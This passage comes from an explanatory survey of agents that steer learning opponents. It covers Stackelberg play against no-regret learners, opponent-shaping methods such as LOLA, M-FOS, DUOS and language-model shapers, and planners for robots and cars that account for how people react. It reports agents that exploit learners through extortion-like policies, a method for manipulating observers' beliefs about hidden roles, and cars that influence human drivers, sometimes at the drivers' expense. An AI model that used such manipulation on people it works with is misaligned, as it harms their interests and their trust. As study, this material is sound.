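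When a steering agent doesn't know a learner's payoffs, how long it must explore depends heavily on the type of learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes games in which a steering agent can find its Stackelberg policy fairly quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many rounds in the number of actions against a mean-based learner. A mean-based learner responds to its whole record, so the steering agent may have to outweigh a long history before it can see the response to a new mixture. This slow memory also makes mean-based learners exploitable when the steering agent already knows their payoffs.

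In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) set the steering agent a more modest goal, which is to find a policy that no nearby policy improves on. The agent searches by changing its average play in small steps. For a fixed level of accuracy, the time required grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game. But it can grow exponentially as the required accuracy increases, and they proved that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable against an agent that uses fictitious play and whose payoffs are unknown.

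### When the best plan is too hard to compute

Even a steering agent that knows everything about the learner may be unable to find its best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proved that, for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Earlier papers by Assos and colleagues had proved a weaker result for fictitious play and a similar one for multiplicative weights. The new proof also covers steering agents that randomise in every round.

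The proof turns a hard problem about networks into a game. The problem is to find the largest set of points with no two directly connected. For each point, the steering agent has one action that makes a rewarding response more attractive to the learner and another that collects the reward but makes that response less attractive. The learner also has "alarm" actions, which become attractive if the steering agent activates two connected points. To collect a large reward, the steering agent has to find a large set of unconnected points, so a good plan would solve the network problem.

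This gives learners limited protection, because the games are worst cases built for the proof and get larger as the number of rounds increases. The result also concerns the best possible plan, whereas a steering agent may be satisfied with its Stackelberg value. An efficient method can calculate the Stackelberg policy when the payoff table is small enough to write out. For each of the learner's actions, it finds the steering agent's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response. It then picks the best of these strategies.

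The table may be too large to write out, though. Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games in which a defender assigns guards to targets before an attacker chooses which target to hit. Ten identical guards can cover 50 targets in about 10 billion ways. Efficient methods exist for some of these games, but finding the best policy becomes NP-hard when guards differ in what they can cover and each can protect a pair of targets at once. Los Angeles International Airport had few enough options to list and used a Stackelberg algorithm to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols.

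The steering agent's problem is much easier in zero-sum games, where Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that it can play a best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round. This earns at least the value of the game, and no plan can exceed that value by more than the learner's regret.

### Several learners at once

The Stackelberg guarantee can fail when a steering agent faces more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The steering agent earns 1 in one outcome and 0 in the other. Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the learners choose the equilibrium it prefers. If they settle on the other outcome, neither has any regret, and the steering agent earns 0 forever.

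The steering agent can do worse than in any of the learners' Nash equilibria. In D'Andrea's second example, the first learner chooses between T and B, the second chooses between L and R, and both score when they play T and L or B and R. The steering agent has only one action. It earns 1 when they play T and R, loses 1 when they play B and L, and otherwise earns nothing. It would average 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners, but they can instead cycle through T and L, then B and R, then B and L. Each learner then scores in two rounds out of three, and no single action would earn it more against the other's play. The steering agent loses a third of a point per round on average.

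The learners' actions are correlated in this cycle, although they aren't communicating. D'Andrea therefore defines a lower benchmark, the correlated Stackelberg value, which allows for the worst such correlation. A steering agent can get arbitrarily close to this value if every learner has no swap regret. In the second example, this value is −1/3, which is what the steering agent earns from the cycle.

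### What the defences cost

A learner that uses a no-swap-regret method to protect itself against steering may give up some reward. Brown and colleagues found games in which, against a no-swap-regret opponent, such a method never earns more than an ordinary no-regret method and sometimes earns less. They also showed that in almost every game without an equilibrium in which both players use a single action, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners could earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg policy.

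Ordinary no-regret learners, however, can be even more exploitable than the earlier example suggests. Brown and colleagues calculated the most a steering agent could earn against any of them. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, this limit is about 1.05 a round, compared with 0.9 for the plan described above. They proved that there is always some no-regret learner against which the steering agent can reach the limit, but that learner has to be specially designed, and in some games the limit can't be reached against any mean-based learner.

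Being predictable can also benefit the learner. *Mean-based algorithms* compares using a known learning rule to moving first in a Stackelberg game, and cites work in which the learner gains along with the steering agent. The experiments with people and machines in the next section give a better idea of who gains in practice.

None of these defences would restore the column player's lost half-point in the U and D game. The column player already has almost no regret or swap regret, and hedging with a restricted Nash response relies on the game being zero-sum. The column player could instead keep choosing L. Against a row player that chooses D 51% of the time, it would lose only 0.02 points a round by doing so. The row player would then average 1.49 and could get 2 by returning to U, which would bring the column player back to 1. A predictor never considers this plan because it assumes its own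 choices can't change how often the row player chooses D.

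## Experiments with steering agents against predicting agents

The steering agents in the previous section usually knew their targets' payoffs, and often their targets' exact learning rules. Experiments test whether people and learning programs can find ways to steer with less information, and whether the agents they steer end up better or worse off.

### People against hidden learning rules

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had people play a market game against computer programs for 40 rounds. In each round, a person and a program each choose how many units of a product to make. The price is 109 minus their combined output, with a minimum of zero, and each unit costs 1 to make. If the person makes q units and the program makes r, the person's profit is (108 − q − r)q, unless the price has hit zero. These are some possible results for a round:

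| | Person makes | Program makes | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| **Both hold back** | 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| **Person leads, program best-responds** | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| **Both flood the market** | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

If a program expects its opponent to make r units, its best response is to make (108 − r)/2, so it makes less when it expects its opponent to make more. A person can exploit this by making 54 units every round, which brings a best-responding program down to 27.

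The players knew that they faced a computer with a fixed method, but not which of these five it was using:

- **Best response** to the person's last output.
- **Fictitious play**, which best-responds to the whole record of the person's outputs.
- **Trial and error**, which changes the program's output by four units a round and reverses direction when its profit falls.
- **Reinforcement learning**, which picks outputs at random but favours those that have earned the most so far.
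- **Imitation**, which copies whichever of the two outputs earned more in the last round.

Dürsch and colleagues added some random variation to every rule except reinforcement learning, which already had it. The table gives average outputs in the main internet experiment, along with how first-time players' profits compared with the equilibrium profit of 1,296:

| Program's rule | People's output | Program's output | First-time players' average profit |
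|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | 52.0 | 27.8 | slightly below equilibrium |
| **Fictitious play** | 46.1 | 31.9 | slightly below equilibrium |
| **Trial and error** | 49.0 | 32.1 | slightly below equilibrium |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 47.5 | 35.7 | clearly lower than against the first three |
| **Imitation** | 46.4 | 48.4 | less than half as much as against the first three |

People earned more than every program except imitation. With practice, their average profit against best response and fictitious play also exceeded the equilibrium profit. Fictitious play was the most successful of the programs, levelling off at a little over 1,000 a round, because people needed many rounds of high output to shift its long record of their past output.

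To test whether people were steering the programs or just predicting them well, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who always knew the program's next output, including the random part. This player chose whatever earned the most that round and ignored its influence on later rounds. People who had played before earned more than this perfect predictor against programs that used best response, trial and error, or reinforcement learning. Dürsch and colleagues point out that people could do this only by influencing what the programs did later. People earned less than the perfect predictor against fictitious play, and much less against imitation.

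Most of those who steered did so by keeping their output high. Against best response, 19% of first-time players made at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds, and the share rose to 32% among people who played again. One player found a more profitable method, repeating a cycle of four outputs with slight variations. Without the random variation, it works like this:

| Person makes | Program makes | Person's profit | Program's profit |
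|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The player floods the market in the first round, which drives the program out in the second, and then collects high profits while the program gradually returns. The cycle earns the player an average of 1,520 per round and the program about 421, whereas steady leadership would earn them 1,458 and 729. The best possible cycle (108, 68, 54, 41) earns the player only 2 more per round than the one the player found. The player commented "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

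Imitation resists this kind of steering because when a person raises output, the program copies the increase instead of cutting its own output, and profits fall for both. Both sides earn the same margin on each unit, so whoever produces more earns more as long as the price is above cost. The imitator earned more than its human opponents, but neither side earned much.

Luck also affected scores. Nine of the ten highest scorers faced the reinforcement learner, and the top player averaged 2,117 a round because the program happened to settle on about 10 units. Incentives affected output too. Internet players, who competed only for a place on a public ranking, made 48.7 units on average. Laboratory players, whose pay depended on their profits, averaged 42.3, still well above equilibrium. People may steer other people less, since average output in a similar earlier experiment with human opponents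 was about 9% below equilibrium.

### An early program that exploits a learner

In 2001, Chang and Kaelbling built a program that could steer an opponent without human help. The opponent used policy hill climbing, a method in which the learner shifts its action probabilities by a small fixed step towards the action that currently looks best.

The fixed step is a weakness because the learner moves just as far for a tiny advantage as for a large one. Suppose a hill climber tries to match its opponent in matching pennies. It starts by playing heads with probability one half and changes that probability by 0.01 each round, always toward the better side. Its opponent shows heads 51% of the time for 50 rounds, and the hill climber moves all the way to always showing heads. The opponent loses only about half a point in total, because its own choices are still close to random. It then shows tails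 every round and wins about 25 points during the 50 rounds the hill climber takes to return to one half. By repeating the cycle, the opponent gains about 0.245 points a round in a game whose equilibrium value is zero.

Chang and Kaelbling's program had to estimate the hill climber's action probabilities and step size from its recent actions. The program played a pure best response while it was winning and changed its strategy as the hill climber caught up. In matching pennies, its average reward stayed above zero. However, the program relied on a description of one particular kind of learner.

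### LOLA and a gain for both sides

LOLA's steering term applies the same idea to any opponent that learns by following the gradient of its own reward. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each agent −1 a round and mutual defection earns −2. The scores below are average rewards per round, with later rounds discounted:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
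|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner and naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| **LOLA and naive learner** | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA and LOLA** | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A naive learner scores 0.45 points more per round against LOLA than against another naive learner. LOLA gains 0.71 from the pairing, about three-fifths of the joint improvement. The naive learner benefits because LOLA rewards it for cooperating, though LOLA does not always cooperate in return.

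Foerster and colleagues built a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its opponent is itself a LOLA learner, but this did not increase the steering agent's advantage. When it played a naive learner, both agents earned −1.46. Against ordinary LOLA, it earned −1.17 and its opponent earned −1.14, both worse than what two ordinary LOLA agents earn against each other.

LOLA in its basic form has access to the opponent's policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that first fits a model to the opponent's observed actions, so the agent predicts its opponent in order to influence it. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents on a grid each score a point for every coin they collect but lose two points when the other agent takes a coin of their colour. Two naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. When two LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about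 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies.

### Shapers that plan over many updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which plans across 100 updates, whereas LOLA looks only one update ahead. M-FOS treats each episode as a single move in a larger game. Before every episode, a neural network takes both agents' current policies as input and outputs the policy that its own agent will use next. The network is trained to maximise its agent's total reward over all the episodes.

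Lu and colleagues compared it with LOLA in three games. Their version of chicken gives both players 0 if they swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player loses a point and the other gains one. The steering agent's average reward comes first in the last two columns:

| Game | Two naive learners | LOLA against naive learner | M-FOS against naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | −1.98, −1.98 | −1.30, −1.52 | −0.51, −2.14 |
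| **Matching pennies** | 0, 0 | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.20, −0.20 |
| **Chicken** | 0, 0 | 0.94, −0.97 | 0.97, −1.03 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA makes the naive learner better off and M-FOS makes it worse off. M-FOS starts by playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates often enough. It then alternates between defecting and playing a policy that gives the learner some reason to cooperate. The learner changes its policy only a little after each episode, so it still cooperates often when M-FOS defects.

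The policy that M-FOS uses to keep the learner cooperating resembles extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. An extortion policy fixes the relationship between the two agents' long-run rewards, whatever the other agent does. With the payoffs used here, one such policy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 0.8 after both agents cooperated;
- 0.3 after the extorter cooperated and its opponent defected;
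- 0.5 after the extorter defected and its opponent cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

If r₁ is the extorter's average reward and r₂ is the opponent's, this policy guarantees that

r₁ + 2 = 3(r₂ + 2)

Whatever the opponent gains over mutual defection, the extorter gains three times as much. If the opponent always defects, both agents score −2. If it always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in five rounds out of seven, so the extorter scores about −0.71 and the opponent about −1.57. That is the opponent's highest possible score, so an opponent that takes the policy as given should cooperate. An extorter can also use a multiple larger than three. As the multiple grows, the scores under full cooperation approach −0.5 for the extorter and −2 for the opponent.

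Lu and colleagues found this behaviour when M-FOS faced a stronger predictor, which could see the policy M-FOS was about to use and calculated its best response with a thousand small improvements. M-FOS earned −0.71 against it with a policy close to extortion. The opponent was exploited despite knowing M-FOS's next policy perfectly, because it treated each new policy as fixed. Lu and colleagues note that it could in principle have resisted by refusing to cooperate until M-FOS changed its policy.

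An agent can get at least −2 by always defecting, so no extortion policy could force the naive learner below that. It scored −2.14 only because it was slow to find its best response.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. This result depended on the optimisation method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better score for each pairing. When trained with the other method, M-FOS cooperated almost completely with LOLA, with scores of −1.03 and −1.02.

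M-FOS has separate networks for playing the game and for steering the opponent. Shaper, the method Khan and colleagues developed, does both with one recurrent network, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only at the end of the series. They tested it in larger games, including a grid-based prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating or defecting takes a sequence of moves:

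| Pairing | Coin Game | Grid-based prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Two naive learners** | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |
| **Shaper and naive learner** | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| **Memoryless shaper and naive learner** | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |

In the grid-based prisoner's dilemma, Shaper roughly quadrupled both agents' rewards. With the memoryless shaper, the naive learner earned more than the agent steering it. But in the Coin Game, both shapers gained reward at the learner's expense. The memoryless shaper also outscored Shaper there, which is one reason Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game too easy to be a good test of steering.

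### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to shape one another. They used Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, which chose each action by producing a single word or letter. The ordinary learner's prompt described the game and gave the result of the last round. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome in the current series of games.

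After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. Going straight against a swerving opponent is the best result for a player in chicken, as in the earlier version. In the stag hunt, two players each choose stag or hare. Stag pays the most, but only if both choose it, while hare pays less but is safe. The average rewards per round were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
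|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited the ordinary learner, which ended up with a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection. Both models cooperated often at first, and then the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation. It held steady at that level for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating. The learner could have earned more by defecting. It may have kept cooperating because by then it rarely tried defecting, so it had little data on what defecting would earn.

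In the stag hunt, 90% of runs with two ordinary learners ended with both choosing hare. With a shaper, both models reliably learned to choose stag, and the ordinary learner gained as much as the shaper.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, leaving the learner's payoffs unchanged. The two agents then settled on cooperation, and the learner earned 2.86 instead of 1.00. With the shaper's usual payoffs, the same training method had reduced the learner's reward to 0.10, so the shaper's goal determined whether the learner was helped or harmed.

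The extra information in the shaper's prompt was not enough to explain these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a summary of the current game, that learner did not become an effective shaper. The shapers also succeeded against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each of these rates.

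The models were small, chose between two actions, and could not talk to each other. Larger models might be better at shaping or at resisting it, and agents that could negotiate or make threats would have other ways to influence each other. Each shaper also trained with the learner it exploited, so the scores don't measure how well it would do against an unfamiliar learner.

### Shaping methods from 2026

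*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces D-BOS, a method for steering what other agents believe. It is for games with hidden roles, such as *Avalon*, where some players secretly work against the rest. The other players observe an agent's actions and update their beliefs about its role by Bayes' rule, as in type-based reasoning. Suppose an observer thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being a traitor. If the agent does something that loyal players do 60% of the time and traitors 20% of the time, the observer's estimate falls to 25%.

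A D-BOS agent calculates how its actions will change observers' beliefs about its role over several steps, and a second network estimates how much reward the resulting beliefs will bring. An earlier method rewarded agents for hiding their roles, but D-BOS can learn to hide or reveal a role depending on which is more useful. D-BOS scored higher than both that method and an ordinary reinforcement learner, with the largest gains in games that mix cooperation and competition. It relies on observers updating their beliefs roughly as the agent expects.

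Most shaping methods need some information about the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule, or must train a new network for each game. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, looked for a method without these requirements. Their system, DUOS, learns an update rule, which changes a policy after each match. The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its matches. During training, they randomly varied the rule's changes to the policy and reinforced those that led to higher reward over a series of up to 100 updates.

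In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and the naive learner it faced both started out cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then reran the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS must have steered it toward cooperation in the original matches by changing its own policy from match to match.

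### When the steered agent gains

Lee and colleagues also tested several earlier shapers against the same kind of naive learner. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 3 each and mutual defection earns 1. In chicken, two swerving players get 3 each, while a player who goes straight against a swerving opponent gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. In the stag hunt, two players who choose stag get 4 each. The table gives the steering agent's average reward per round, followed by the naive learner's:

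| Steering agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LOLA with a model of the opponent** | 2.90, 2.60 | −0.02, 0.02 | 3.18, 2.34 | 3.74, 3.73 |
| **M-FOS** | 3.88, 1.08 | 0.47, −0.47 | 3.91, 0.98 | 3.93, 3.94 |
| **Shaper** | 3.53, 1.57 | 0.13, −0.13 | 3.92, 0.98 | 3.82, 3.85 |
| **DUOS** | 3.96, 0.90 | 0.19, −0.19 | 3.51, 1.74 | 3.36, 2.49 |

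In matching pennies, the steering agent can win only what its opponent loses. In the stag hunt, the same outcome is best for both the steering agent and the learner, so three of the four methods led both agents close to the maximum. In chicken, the steering agent does best by going straight and getting the learner to swerve. This is bad for the learner, though better than a crash.

In the prisoner's dilemma, steering can help or hurt the learner, because the steering agent wants the learner to cooperate but may not want to cooperate in return. An opponent that quickly finds its best response has some protection. It will cooperate only if this gives it at least as much reward as mutual defection, so an extorter can keep most of the gains but must leave it a share. A learner that changes its policy in small steps lacks this protection, because it can go on cooperating for some time after cooperation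 has stopped benefiting it. M-FOS, DUOS and the language-model shaper each pushed a learner below its mutual-defection reward in this way.

LOLA left the naive learner much better off than the other methods. It looks only one update ahead, so it does not plan to build up the learner's cooperation and exploit it later. Agents that plan further ahead usually earned more in these experiments, and more of what they earned came from making the learner worse off.

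Steering can also fail to help when both agents want the same thing. DUOS played the stag hunt against a naive learner, using a rule it had learned only in the prisoner's dilemma. Each earned less than its counterpart did when any of the other three shapers played the naive learner.

### Shapers against other shapers

A shaper trained to exploit naive learners may do badly against anything else. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned 1.42 and Shaper 1.35 when they played each other, not much more than from mutual defection. In chicken, both usually refused to swerve, and they earned 0.06 and 0.26. Lu and colleagues had seen the same problem with two LOLA agents, which averaged −85.96 in the version of chicken where a crash costs 100 points. (Lee and colleagues' copy of Shaper fell slightly short of their own reproduction target in the prisoner's dilemma, so its scores in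 that game may be a little low.)

Training against a wider range of opponents helped DUOS. It spent 40% of its initial training playing copies of itself and another 40% playing naive learners. When copies of it met in the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. Lee and colleagues also trained opponents specifically to exploit DUOS and added them to its training, which cut the amount it could lose to such an opponent in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144 per round.

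DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament even though it scored lower than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. The tournament counted total reward, so an agent gained more by cooperating with an opponent that scored slightly higher than by narrowly beating one when both scores were low.

DUOS was less successful in the larger Coin Game, where it could only scale an ordinary learning update up or down. Training led it to leave the update almost unchanged, so it learned much like a naive learner and did not shape its opponents.

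## Robots and cars that ignore their effect on people

An agent that ignores its influence on others can do badly even when nobody is trying to exploit it, as when two naive learners end up in mutual defection. Robots that move among people face this problem every day. Pedestrians and drivers make room for one another, and a robot that doesn't predict this may find no clear path.

### Forecast first, then plan

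Mobile robots and self-driving cars commonly work in a loop:

1. Sensors locate the people and vehicles nearby.
2. A model forecasts where each of them will go over the next few seconds.
3. A planner looks for the best path around those forecasts, weighing speed against the risk of collision.
4. The robot follows the first part of that path, then starts again with new observations.

Let r be the robot's path, f the paths of everyone around it, and z what the robot has observed so far. The planner chooses r to minimise the average of a cost c(r, f), with f drawn from the forecast p(f | z). The robot's path appears in the cost but not in the forecast, so the forecast of people's paths is the same whichever path the robot takes.

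The predictors described earlier could at least plan for immediate reactions, such as a tit-for-tat player's retaliation, but a robot with a fixed forecast ignores even those.

### Why the robot freezes

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". When a crowd exceeds a certain density, a planner that ignores the robot's effect on people rates every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a needless detour.

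Uncertainty seems the obvious cause. A person walking steadily now could be in many places five seconds from now, so the areas the planner must avoid grow until they fill the room. Many researchers therefore tried to make the forecasts more precise.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that precise predictions of where people will walk are not enough. If the robot knows everyone's path exactly, and those paths don't depend on what it does, each additional person takes up space and never frees any, so the robot's best path can only get worse. Adding uncertainty makes it worse still.

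For example, three people might walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. The people and the robot are each half a metre wide. This leaves 1.5 metres of free space beside the people, but if they are evenly spaced, that space is split into four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, each too narrow for the robot. If the people moved slightly closer together, the robot could pass. A planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for the possibility that they would make room for the robot, however accurate its forecast.

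The robot's caution can also hide its prediction error. If it waits by the wall, nobody has a reason to step aside, so people behave as it predicted. The learners in the penalty game got stuck in a similar way.

### Forecasting the robot as part of the crowd

Trautman and Krause's solution was to forecast everyone's paths jointly, with the robot as one more member of the crowd. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over smooth paths for each person and for the robot. It multiplies these together and then lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come close. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies by

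1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, this factor is 0.01 when the two would collide, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h.

The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path in that combination. In the corridor, a combination in which the people shift slightly can be more probable than one in which the robot stops, because a small shift barely changes their usual paths. If someone doesn't make room, the robot updates its forecast from new observations and goes around them.

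Trautman first tested the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian crossing a crowd. Its paths averaged 370 pixels in length, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that used separate forecasts. The people in the video had made room for the pedestrian and could not react to the robot, so the runs tested only whether the planner anticipated the gaps.

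The live test took place in a Caltech cafeteria, where a robot crossed 6 metres of floor among lunchtime crowds. Trautman followed it and stopped it whenever it came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision looked imminent. These are the shares of runs that ended this way:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate forecasts, several possible destinations per person** | 126 | 63% |
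| **Joint forecast, simpler model of each person** | 89 | 28% |
| **Joint forecast, several possible destinations per person** | 108 | 19% |

The middle planner had a poorer model of each individual than the first, but it was less than half as likely to have an unsafe run. Modeling how people make room therefore mattered more than modeling where each person was heading. The planner with separate forecasts often crept along the edge of the room to avoid the crowd, and its steering wasn't precise enough to keep it off the walls.

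A fourth planner, which only adjusted the robot's speed along a straight line, could not make progress at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, each planner that attempted the crossing usually failed. People steering the robot by remote control never needed an emergency stop in 85 runs.

Trautman knew which planner was running and decided when to stop it, which could have affected the results. But the gap between 63% and 19% is large, and the planners faced similar conditions over about three months of testing.

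Robots with better forecasts can still stall in crowds. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for how people are moving, and reports no collisions in 300 trials. But the share of trials in which the robot ran out of time rose from 7% to 59% as the crowds became denser. Unlike in the original freezing problem, collision-free paths existed, but the planner favoured ones that made little progress and waited for the crowd to clear.

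### A car that plans for the driver's reaction

A robot can go beyond expecting people to make room and choose its actions based on the reactions they will cause. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that predicts how a nearby driver would best respond to each plan it considers, then picks the plan with the best outcome for itself. This is the Stackelberg arrangement from the earlier games, with the car moving first.

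The car needs to know what the driver wants. Sadigh and colleagues estimated this from recorded driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. If u is the car's plan, v the driver's response, and R the car's reward, the car improves its plan by following

∂R/∂u + (∂v/∂u)(∂R/∂v)

The second term is the steering term. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle sets ∂v/∂u to zero.

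Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second and wants equally to match the speed of the car ahead. The driver's reward is −(v − 30)² − (v − u)², where v is here the driver's speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. The driver's best response is v = (30 + u)/2, so ∂v/∂u is one half. If the car ahead slows by 2 metres per second, the driver can be expected to slow by 1.

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes a test with ten people in a driving simulator. In the control condition, the car tried only to keep up its speed and avoid collisions. In the others, it also earned reward for a particular effect on the driver:

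- **To slow the driver down**, it merged in front. The drivers braked, whereas in the control condition they kept speeding up.
- **To make the driver change lanes**, it blocked two lanes at once. The drivers moved into the third, to the left or right as the car intended.
- **To send the driver through an intersection first**, it backed up slightly. Drivers went first significantly more often than in the control condition.

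These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation without anyone programming them, and the drivers reacted in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted. The car can also influence drivers just to arrive sooner. A poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* contrasts a car that merges ahead of a driver, expecting the driver to brake, with one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that planning for the driver's reaction was more efficient. The car can gain some of that efficiency by making things worse for the driver, and whether such influence is acceptable is a separate question.

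### Predicting a changing opponent, with and without influence

Sadigh's car plans for a driver's immediate reactions, but drivers also learn. A driver might slow down the first time an autonomous car brakes for no apparent reason, and overtake it the next time they meet. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), Xie, Losey and colleagues use this example to introduce a robot that learns how its behaviour in one episode affects its opponent's strategy in the next.

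An encoder network converts the robot's record of the last episode into a short list of numbers representing the other agent's predicted next strategy. The robot's policy takes these numbers as input. During training, a second network uses them to predict what the robot will experience in the next episode, so the robot never needs to observe the strategy directly.

Xie and colleagues trained two versions of their agent, a predictor that maximised reward in the current episode only and a shaper that maximised reward over all future episodes. Both had the same kind of opponent model, so comparing them shows what planning to influence the opponent adds.

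In the main test, two robot arms played air hockey, and the striker always aimed away from where the other robot had last blocked. A standard reinforcement learner without an opponent model specialised in one side of the table and blocked 44% of shots, while the full method blocked 91%.

The blocking robot also earned a bonus for blocks on the left. Against the predictor, the striker aimed left, middle and right equally often. The shaper got the striker to aim left 41% of the time, close to the 50% maximum for a striker that never aims at the same place twice in a row. The predictor earned an average of 1.0 per shot, about 13% less than the shaper's 1.15, because it ignored its influence on the striker.

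In some of the other tests, the robot had nothing to gain by influencing the other agent. In two driving simulations, for instance, another car merged into whichever lane the robot had last used to pass. The robot had to predict the merge, but all the lanes were equally good for passing, so it had no reason to influence which one the other car chose. Predicting an opponent without planning to influence it is a disadvantage only when some of the opponent's strategies are better for the agent than others and the agent's own behaviour affects which one the opponent adopts.

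Xie and colleagues also tested the predictor against a human expert. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the standard learner blocked 18. They had planned to test the shaper too, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shots were less regular than the robot's. The shaper's advantage in influencing an opponent is therefore untested on people.

### Counting on others to yield

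A planner can also overestimate its influence. Trautman considered a forecast in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, and rejected it because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. Sadigh's original planner used the same reward function for all drivers, but Sadigh notes that some drivers will never brake to let another car in. In a later version, the car edges towards the next lane to test how the driver there reacts before it commits to changing lanes.

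Overestimating the chance that another driver will yield can be much worse than underestimating it. Suppose merging ahead earns 5 points if the other driver yields and loses 50 if the driver doesn't, while waiting earns 0. Merging is better than waiting only if the driver yields more than 91% of the time. A car that puts the chance at 95% expects to gain 2.25 points by merging, but if the true chance is 80%, it loses 6 on average. A car that wrongly expects nobody to yield keeps waiting and earns 0.

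Training on recorded traffic can produce this overconfidence. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains a model on driving logs to answer "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" But the logs only show that X and B's response occurred together, and X may not have caused the response.

Suppose half of oncoming cars slow down for reasons unrelated to the drivers waiting to pull out in front of them. The waiting drivers pull out 90% of the time when the oncoming car is slowing and 10% of the time when it isn't, so the oncoming car slowed in 90% of the recorded cases where someone pulled out. A planner that treats this as the effect of pulling out will predict a 90% chance of being let in. If pulling out has no effect on oncoming cars, the chance is only 50%.

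### Joint prediction and planning in 2026

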